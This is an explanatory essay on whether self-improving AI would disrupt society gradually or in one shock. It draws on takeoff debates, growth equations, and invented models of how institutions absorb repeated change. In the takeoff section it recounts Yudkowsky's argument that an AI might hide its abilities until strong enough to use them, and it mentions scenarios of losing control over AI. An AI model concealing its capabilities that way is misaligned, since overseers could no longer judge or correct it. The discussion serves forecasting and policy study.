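# Whether self-improving AI would disrupt society cumulatively or in a single shock

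## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their successors. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a survey by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, traces the idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. Turing and Good were concerned with how far and how fast machines could improve. The question here is how repeated improvement would affect the people and institutions around the machines. Laws, school curricula, professional habits and ordinary beliefs about what a computer can do all take time to change. If better systems keep arriving, their disruptions might add up. Society might instead go through one large upheaval and then settle down, or strain might build for years with few visible effects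 and then cause a sudden breakdown.

Software engineering shows the difference. Suppose AI had stopped improving in 2024, when chatbots could write a short piece of code for a programmer to copy into a file. Firms would have added a rule or two about copied code, universities would have changed their exercises, and the profession would have settled after some years. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its own engineers' work kept changing instead. In 2025 they began using coding agents, programs that could write and edit entire files. These were followed by agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. A rule about copied code is not much help to an engineer who no longer types code. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase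 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but human review of all that code had become a bottleneck.

A disruption is a change that makes existing rules, skills, jobs or beliefs work badly until people adjust them. Absorption time is how long an institution, a labour market or a person takes to absorb half of a disruption. A discrete shock is one bounded disruption, after which society adjusts to a new stable state. Disruption is cumulative when each change arrives before people have absorbed the last, so that the effects add up or reinforce one another. For example, if a profession has an absorption time of two years, half the strain from a single shock remains after two years, a quarter after four, and about 3% after ten. If an equally large disruption arrives every six months instead, 84% of the first remains when the second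 arrives. At two years, just before the fifth, the remaining strain adds up to about 2.6 times the original disruption, compared with 0.5 times after a single shock. These numbers are invented and rest on the optimistic assumption that people adjust at the same pace however many changes they are already coping with.

The six months in this example are the generation time, the time between one AI system and the successor it helps to build. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how generation time could shrink. If each model does more of the work than the last, the next would arrive sooner, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it starts helping to build another. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October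 2026. Those gaps of a month or two are only a rough guide to generation time, because training runs can overlap and one model may not have helped much with the next.

### How much of the work AI does

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that writers use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology. Others, including Anthropic, reserve it for full automation. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Weak recursion is common in history: smiths used iron to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion would mean a technology that autonomously plans and carries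 out the development of its successor, and the post finds no instance of it in history. The term is therefore of little use unless the writer also specifies the degree of human involvement.

Self-improving AI can involve three degrees of automation in AI research. In the first, AI assists human researchers, who choose the problems, design the experiments and delegate parts of the work. In the second, AI does most of the work under human direction. It writes the code and runs the experiments, while people decide what is worth trying and which results to believe. In the third, AI builds its successor alone, people at most supervise, and the supply of computing power determines how fast AI improves.

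By October 2026, Anthropic was between using AI as an assistant and having AI do most of the work under human direction. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, while human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. No public evidence shows an AI system building its successor alone.

The finding about human control comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders can check little of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed the outline of the finding. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which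 he summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to The Indian Express, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon.

How independently AI works and how much it speeds up AI research are different measurements. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though humans were still in charge. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed it; she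 works at METR but was giving her own opinion. The threshold doesn't require AI to work alone, so people could keep control of AI research and still produce new systems faster than schools or courts can adjust to them.

Two stronger terms describe the course of progress. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stop growing. A company whose models improve faster each year has not shown this if it is also buying ever more chips. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, because a one-point gain in capability has been raising research productivity by about 9%, and 15% is needed. An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI's own research. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability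 that goes to infinity in finite time, whereas 80,000 Hours uses it for something less extreme, such as three years of progress in one year. In 1965, Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop is limited by some input that AI cannot replace. Even complete automation of AI research would not settle how capability would progress, and still less how its effects on society would unfold.

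### Three questions that often run together

One question is whether capability rises smoothly or jumps. A smooth rise can still be fast, and it can speed up. On Anthropic's index, the line became about twice as steep around October 2025, but it did not jump. Customers can see jumps where a laboratory's researchers see smooth progress, because the laboratory can improve its models every week but release a product only every few months.

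Whether the social effects rise smoothly or jump depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first demonstration to ordinary use, and partly on which capability has grown. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, meaning skill at easily checked tasks such as optimising code, from broad ones, meaning skill across the varied tasks of the economy. Narrow skill is enough to sustain the self-improvement loop, so AI research could accelerate while most offices and hospitals change little. Cunningham and colleagues add that people may keep doing a job after it becomes automatable, if adoption is slow or regulation stands in the way.

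Whether society recovers between steps depends on how the generation time, together with the delay of diffusion, compares with the absorption time of the institution in question. The answer will therefore differ between institutions facing the same sequence of models. The shape of the two curves is not enough to settle it. A jump may be followed by ten quiet years in which everyone catches up, and a smooth, fairly slow rise may still be too fast for a legislature that needs a decade to revise a statute.

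### Four combinations

Capability and social effect can each be smooth or sudden, which gives four cases.

| | Social effects rise smoothly | Social effects jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises smoothly** | Programmers hand over a little more of their code each year | AI finds steadily more software flaws until repair teams fall behind |
| **Capability jumps** | AI becomes a brilliant drug designer overnight, but clinical trials still take years | AI that can do a whole office job appears, and firms install it within months |

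The case where both are smooth is the easiest to miss while it is happening. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI-testing firm EquiStamp, says "there's no single point" at which computers take over coding, but they write all of the code in more and more places. He compares this with chess, where people at first beat computers, then people working with computers were briefly the strongest, and finally computers no longer needed human help.

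Steady growth in AI capability can still cause a sudden break, because institutions can handle only so much. Suppose a team can repair 100 software flaws a day, and AI tools report 60 a day at first, rising by 10% a month. The team keeps up for five months, and nothing seems wrong. In the sixth month, reports reach 106 a day and a backlog forms. After a year they reach 188 a day, and the backlog grows by 88 daily, even though reports never jumped. The team's limit is a simple threshold, a level of accumulated strain beyond which a small further change causes a large and possibly irreversible one. The accumulative risk hypothesis extends this reasoning to whole societies, which many small harms would weaken until a modest event broke them.

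Something like the first part of that story has happened. In the early weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in important software, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious ones. Anthropic reports that the difficulty in cyber defence has moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. In the same account, it says that every capability it can measure has stayed on one curve. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion code submissions in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, so four weeks brought more than the whole previous year. The company was straining to add capacity, but the platform kept running. Anthropic is describing its own product in the Glasswing case, and a repair backlog is far from a collapse, but both cases show how a steady rise can use up an institution's spare capacity.

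Conversely, a capability that arrives suddenly can spread slowly. In one scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, ten million digital AI researchers work in a datacentre while daily life goes on much as before, and less than a year later there are 300 million, smarter than any human. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a new drug takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials, instant laboratory work only cuts the total from ten years to eight. Anthropic likewise argues that even in its most extreme scenario, where AI builds its own successors, more intelligence would not shorten the wait to see what a drug does over decades of use, or allow an election earlier than the constitution permits.

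This is more reassuring for some kinds of work than for others. 80,000 Hours expects that digital workers could move directly into existing jobs and so spread far faster than earlier technologies. A firm that already runs on software wouldn't need to rebuild a factory to use them, so in that kind of work a sudden gain in capability might well have sudden social effects.

### Why the answer matters

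Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the policy institute RAND, says in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare. What to prepare depends on whether the disruption would be cumulative or come in a single shock. A single shock calls for backup systems, someone with the authority to switch things off, and income support for a year or two, followed by money for rebuilding. These measures can end once society is stable in its new state.

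Under cumulative disruption, such measures end too early. Temporary support runs out as the next system arrives, and a retraining course prepares people for a job that has changed again by the time they finish. A lasting ability to adjust would help, and that requires rules with fixed revision dates, regulators with permanent technical staff, and training that people return to throughout their careers. If strain builds slowly and then suddenly breaks something, a country needs both kinds of preparation, as well as a way to measure the strain while everything still appears to work.

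A slow transition can also be dangerous. 80,000 Hours associates an intelligence explosion of 3 to 12 months with sudden loss of control over AI or sudden concentration of power, and a transition of 5 to 20 years with gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little. It also considers a fast explosion that follows a longer period of visibly strange developments. The delay would leave more time to prepare, but by then the world might have fiercer conflicts and far more robots.

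The value of a pause in AI development also depends on the pattern. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, so that social structures and safety research can keep up. A pause helps directly if disruption is cumulative, because it lengthens the generation time and lets people adapt to changes that have already happened. It would only delay a single shock, and would help only as far as people used the time to prepare.

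## Theoretical models of AI improving AI

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good did not say how much each machine would improve on the last, or how long it would take to build, and most of the later disagreement is about these two quantities. They also matter for society, because adjusting to a long run of small improvements is very different from adjusting to a single enormous one.

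### The debate over takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a 2008 debate about the speed of takeoff between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and nobody can name the day everything changed. Yudkowsky expected human-like AI to become superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, because of extra computing power and the AI's contributions to its own improvement.

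Yudkowsky later made the point with computer chips. Transistor density had been doubling about every 18 months, with engineers thinking at human speed. He asked why the pace should stay the same if they thought a million times faster. If progress sped up by the same factor, the next doubling would take 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would slow progress long before that, and much of the mathematics of self-improvement is an attempt to work out by how much.

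In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff and proposed a test for it. As described by AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, the test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%. Christiano's takeoff is therefore slow only compared with Yudkowsky's view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" only for one that lasts decades or centuries.

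Christiano reasoned that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the worse one would already have been valuable. Weaker AI would therefore transform the world before the strongest systems arrived. Governments would have had some warning and practice by then, but they would also still be dealing with the upheaval caused by weaker AI. This is close to cumulative disruption, whereas Yudkowsky's takeoff is close to a single shock. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

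Yudkowsky replied that precursors can exist without transforming society. Self-driving cars might be technically ready for years while regulators keep them off the road, but a dangerous AI would not need approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to use them. In either case, little would show in economic statistics before the end. He also doubted that progress itself had to be gradual. The steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. Companies do select AI for usefulness, he argued, so they would have found such easy gains earlier.

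Even if AI improves smoothly, it may fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an economy in which AI grows steadily but hardly affects total output until it is about to overtake everything else. In a reply, a commenter considers AI workers that are perfect substitutes for people and whose output grows exponentially. If their output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI went from almost nothing to matching human output, which also doubled the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow. If their output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. AI has then added just 12% to the economy over the preceding four years, so the takeoff fails the test.

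Christiano thought that AI which is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky thought the interval between them might be a month, or even an hour, and compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny, smooth change in the material can produce an enormous change in the result. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations, but if the factor is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

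The evidence so far favours Christiano about the interval. Coding agents have been helping to build their successors since 2025 and have remained mediocre at it for well over a year. But Yudkowsky's point about thresholds doesn't depend on how long they stay mediocre, and the mathematical models partly support it.

### One equation, three futures

Many of these models start from the same equation:

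dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r expresses how much existing capability helps to produce more. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. Doubling capability less than doubles the rate if r is below 1 and more than doubles it if r is above 1. Each case in the table starts at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

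| Time since start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

After three months, a measurement error of 5% would hide the difference between the three cases. At two years, capability reaches 4 in the slowest case and 7.4 in the exponential case, while the third curve has gone to infinity at a vertical asymptote, or singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinite capability. Some limit would stop the growth first, just as crowding eventually stops the exponential growth of an animal population. The equation could still describe the growth well over a very wide range of capability.

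It is also unclear what A should measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even become infinite through an ordinary improvement. If a machine's accuracy on a set of tasks reaches 100%, its average time between mistakes on those tasks becomes infinite, although it may be no better at anything else. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, behaves somewhat like this.

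The economist Charles Jones offered an account in 1995 of where the exponent comes from. In his model of research,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A now stands for technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The positive number β expresses how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence for this from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

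AI could change this by doing the research itself. Let A measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. A fixed stock of chips can then run twice as many AI researchers whenever A doubles, so the exponent on A rises from 1−β to 1+λ−β. Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Replacing a laboratory's fixed human staff with AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips then raises the exponent from 0.5, the slowest column in the table, to 1.5, the fastest, although research has become no easier. If β were 1.2, however, the exponent would be only 0.8, and A's growth rate would fall over time even with full automation. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Ord adds that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, and he treats it as a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

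### Why generation time matters

In the simple equation, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is instead A multiplied by its own logarithm, A grows as an exponential of an exponential. Its percentage growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date.

He then drops a more basic assumption of the equation, that improvement is continuous. AI companies improve their systems in discrete generations, with each model helping to build the next. If each generation takes a fixed time, only finitely many can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there is no asymptote, however large the improvements become. To get one, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Capability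 must also grow without limit over those generations, but each gain can be small. Ord proves that these two conditions are independent, so even gigantic improvements cannot compensate for a generation time that shrinks too slowly.

An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect of shrinking doubling times. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because chips have to be made and models have to be trained. The first five doublings still take just under four years, but after that there is one doubling a month, so speed grows exponentially, about 4,000-fold a year, and never becomes infinite.

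Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI agent might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but this would improve only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, a period of rising growth rates as AI shortens the generation time, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

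The period of rising growth rates may be the hardest for society, because the last interval between systems would be a poor guide to the next. Forecasting from data is also least reliable in this period. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would be no asymptote, though the first three months might suggest one. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are at least easier to measure than intelligence.

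### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues work out what self-sustaining acceleration would require. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. They measure the strength of each link in this loop as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities to get the strength of the loop, then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. A total above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration, a total of exactly 1 means steady exponential growth, and a total below 1 means a falling growth rate. The total plays the same role as r in the simple equation.

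Suppose, using invented numbers, that improving algorithms by 1% raises capability by 0.5%, and that raising capability by 1% raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the direct effect of existing algorithms on discovery is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth fades. If the laboratory's models become somewhat more useful to its researchers, so that the 0.8 rises to 1.2, the total becomes 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself, though at first nobody would notice much difference.

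They calibrate this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On past trends, gaining one point on the index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. This implies that research effort must rise by 15% whenever efficiency does, or efficiency growth slows. So each point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

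The 9% that they compare with this threshold comes from a rough comparison of two models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% a point would have meant more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also concerns human tasks, and research depends on computing power as well as on people. If the true gain were twofold, the rate would be about 4% a point.

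But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the first eight points raised productivity by only a fifth and the next eight brought it to four times its original level, the early points would have been worth 2% each and the later ones 16%, just above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting that into their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold moves back up.

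The calibration is thus too fragile to show which side of the line AI research is on. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call it "very loose" and a first draft. It is more useful for identifying what outsiders would need to know, above all how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity, on which there is almost no direct evidence.

### Bottlenecks and narrow progress

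A loop that passes the threshold may drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would cause "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance.

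Computing power could be a tighter limit. One estimate is that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A million AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them. Some algorithmic advances also help only in very large training runs, so a discovery might achieve little until the company had built more data centres. A shortage of good data, or of human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, could also hold the loop back.

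In a second loop, better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which produce better models. This can work for a single company even while AI makes little difference to the economy as a whole. It is slower than the loop through algorithms, but it can relieve some of the shortages that would otherwise stop the algorithmic loop. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

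The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities further weakens the link between self-improvement and its effects on society. AI can improve itself with narrow skills alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad skills may benefit less and less from better algorithms, because many ordinary tasks lack good data or a quick way to tell good answers from bad ones. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics while progressing slowly in messier work.

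However, progress in a narrow area may spread to others. An AI system trying to improve its own benchmark scores could find a way to learn from very few examples, and that method might work just as well for nursing or law. Many occupations would then be affected at once, after years of acceleration inside laboratories that most people had barely noticed. The wider economy would have shown little sign of the coming change.

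### What a weak loop can still do

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that self-improving AI could disrupt society even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The paper defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The numerator is the gain in research productivity from more capable AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system. The denominator is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1.

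Burtsev starts with a scenario without feedback, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level competence, arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. He then adds feedback of various strengths, with a half-year delay between a gain in capability and its effect on research.

| Strength of feedback in Burtsev's model | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
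|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Too weak to sustain itself | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Slightly above the threshold for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Clearly above it for a time | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Far above it for a time | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

In the weak case the reproduction number stays below a fifth of the critical value, but AGI still comes about 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence about 22 years earlier. The later milestone moves more because the help adds up over time. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different cases and placed the two milestones at arbitrary points on his scale, so these results are not forecasts. The 24 years are loosely based on expert surveys, and the 96 then follow from his assumptions about how research gets harder.

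With weak feedback, the two milestones in the table are half a century apart, long enough for most institutions to adjust to one before the other arrives. With very strong feedback, they are less than six months apart, and a school or a court would experience them as a single shock. In every case with strong feedback, the burst ends as research becomes harder. A scientific breakthrough could then open up new possibilities and start another burst, so Burtsev's model also allows a series of shocks with quieter periods between them.

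In these models, more money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is not in itself a sign of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may still look slow. Laboratories can also form a self-amplifying system together even if none has a self-amplifying loop on its own, provided improvements spread between them readily enough. A regulator who inspected each laboratory separately could miss this.

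### How much AI contributes now

The models' results depend on how strongly AI helps AI research. The companies' figures on automation are striking, but they may not settle that question. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic has risen from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% now. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

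The speed-up test has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which makes it a clear case of narrow capability. Anthropic cautions against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. Its evidence on judgement is weaker. The company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic chose these moments because the human had done badly. At 127 others, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

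In another experiment, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The computing cost roughly $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

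METR's central estimate, however, is that capability at Anthropic has been growing only 1.9 times as fast as before, even though engineers were merging eight times as much code. Amdahl's law can explain the difference. If half of the work of building a model went eight times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. The real proportions are not public, but the example shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of progress.

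Anthropic goes further than its published figures allow when it argues that they imply "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. A company that becomes twice as productive and stays there will move faster, but it will not keep speeding up. For that, each new model has to add enough productivity to make up for the growing difficulty of the research, and the figures do not show whether it does.

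### Society in the models

These equations treat society mainly as a source of researchers, money and chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that society could also slow AI development, since local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. They suspect that adjustment costs rise with the speed of change, but their model has no term for outdated laws or professions that are still retraining.

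This omission matters because a society can fall behind without any of the thresholds being reached. Ord considers a case in which AI research runs ten times as fast but the shape of the curve doesn't change. Each year then brings a decade's worth of progress without an explosion. If the profession in the earlier example, with its absorption time of two years, used to face a disruption every five years, about 18% of the strain from one remained when the next arrived. At ten times the pace, disruptions arrive every six months, and 84% of the strain remains each time.

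## Models of how fast society absorbs repeated change

Carrying that arithmetic forward over many AI generations gives a simple model of repeated disruption. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Each generation of AI adds one unit of disruption, and society absorbs half of whatever is left every 36 months. If releases come every T months, a stock of S units just after one release becomes

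1 + S × 2^(−T/36)

just after the next. The stock rises until society absorbs a full unit between releases, which is exactly what the next release puts back. From then on it returns to 1/(1 − 2^(−T/36)) after every release. That is 2.0 units if releases come every 36 months, 4.8 if they come every 12 and 9.2 if they come every 6.

The stock takes years to level off. With a release every six months, it reaches 5.1 units after three years and 8.4 after ten, although no release is larger than the first. After three years, the burden is little more than half its eventual level.

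### When the intervals shrink

Suppose instead that the first interval between generations is 12 months and each later one is 30% shorter than the last. The second is 8.4 months and the third is 5.9, and the total never exceeds 40 months, however many generations there are. After 40 months, 46% of the first disruption still remains. The tenth generation arrives in month 38, three weeks after the ninth, when 8.2 of the ten units of disruption are still unabsorbed.

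Seven of those ten generations arrive within about a year. An institution that needs three years to absorb half of a change would experience them as roughly one change seven times as large. The single shock is therefore a limiting case of cumulative disruption, reached when the generation time falls far below the absorption time. A software firm with an absorption time of two months would have dealt with 98% of the first disruption before the second arrived, and would notice unabsorbed disruption build up only towards the end of the same ten generations.

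Taken literally, the shrinking intervals fit infinitely many generations into 40 months and produce an infinite stock. A minimum generation time, which Ord thinks very likely, rules that out. But even with a minimum of one month, the stock would climb towards 52 units over the following years if each generation added a full unit.

### Smaller steps

That last condition is the model's main weakness. In the model, halving the interval between releases doubles the disruption each year. In practice, more frequent releases may be smaller, and a laboratory that ships a modest update every month may disturb its customers no more over a year than one that ships a single large update.

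The table holds the total at one unit a year and changes only the size of the steps.

| Months between releases | Units per release | Stock just before a release | Stock just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The average stock of disruption is about 4.3 units in every row. It equals the amount arriving each year multiplied by the average time a unit lasts, which is 4.3 years when half disappears every three years. The average doubles if the yearly total doubles, but it stays the same if that total arrives in smaller, more frequent pieces. More frequent releases are therefore weak evidence that the average stock has risen.

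Step size matters only when harm is non-linear, for instance when a fifth unit of strain does more damage than the first four. Suppose an institution stops working properly whenever its accumulated strain is above a threshold of 5. Large releases every three years push it over the threshold for nine or ten months each time, while smaller monthly releases never do. If the threshold is 4, monthly releases keep the institution above it permanently, while three-yearly releases leave it below the threshold for about 15 months of each cycle. So nobody can tell whether society would cope better with rare large releases or frequent small ones without knowing where the threshold is.

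### When change is too fast

A threshold of this kind depends on how much strain has accumulated. In rate-induced tipping, an idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems, a system fails because conditions change too fast rather than too far. A forest might spread uphill to keep pace with slow warming, for example, but die out if the same warming came within a few decades.

The simple model cannot tip in this way because it assumes that absorption rises in proportion to strain, without limit. A society carrying nine units of strain absorbs nine times as much each month as a society carrying one. Real institutions have limited staff, and overload can make them slower because experienced people resign and those who stay spend their time on complaints about the backlog.

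A second invented example adds this effect. Let y be the distance between what an institution does and what conditions now require, and let r be the speed at which conditions change, in units per year:

dy/dt = r − y(1 − y/4)

The second term is the speed at which the institution catches up. It rises with the gap to a peak of one unit a year when the gap is 2, then declines. Beyond a gap of 4 it is negative, so the institution falls further behind even if conditions stop changing.

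Suppose conditions change by ten units in total. At 0.75 units a year, this takes a little over 13 years. The gap settles at about one unit, and the institution closes it once the change is over. At 2 units a year, the gap passes 4 units after 3.1 years and the institution collapses. Conditions have then moved only 6.3 units, a point the institution would have passed safely at the slower pace. Above one unit a year, the gap keeps growing as long as the change continues, so the institution survives only if the change ends soon enough.

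### Queues for retraining

Policy discussions of AI and jobs already contrast fast and slow versions of the same change. In *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* (2025), the European think tank CFG proposes that the European Union test its welfare, education and tax systems against a scenario in which half of knowledge work becomes automatable within 3 to 5 years, instead of 20 to 25. CFG does not predict that this will happen.

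Applied to this scenario with the same absorption time of 36 months, the first model gives a peak of about 33% of knowledge work disrupted and not yet absorbed if the change takes four years, and about 11% if it takes twenty. The total burden, measured as strain multiplied by the years it lasts, is the same in both cases because the slow version spreads it over a much longer period. Concluding that the fast version is worse overall therefore requires a reason to think a high peak does extra damage.

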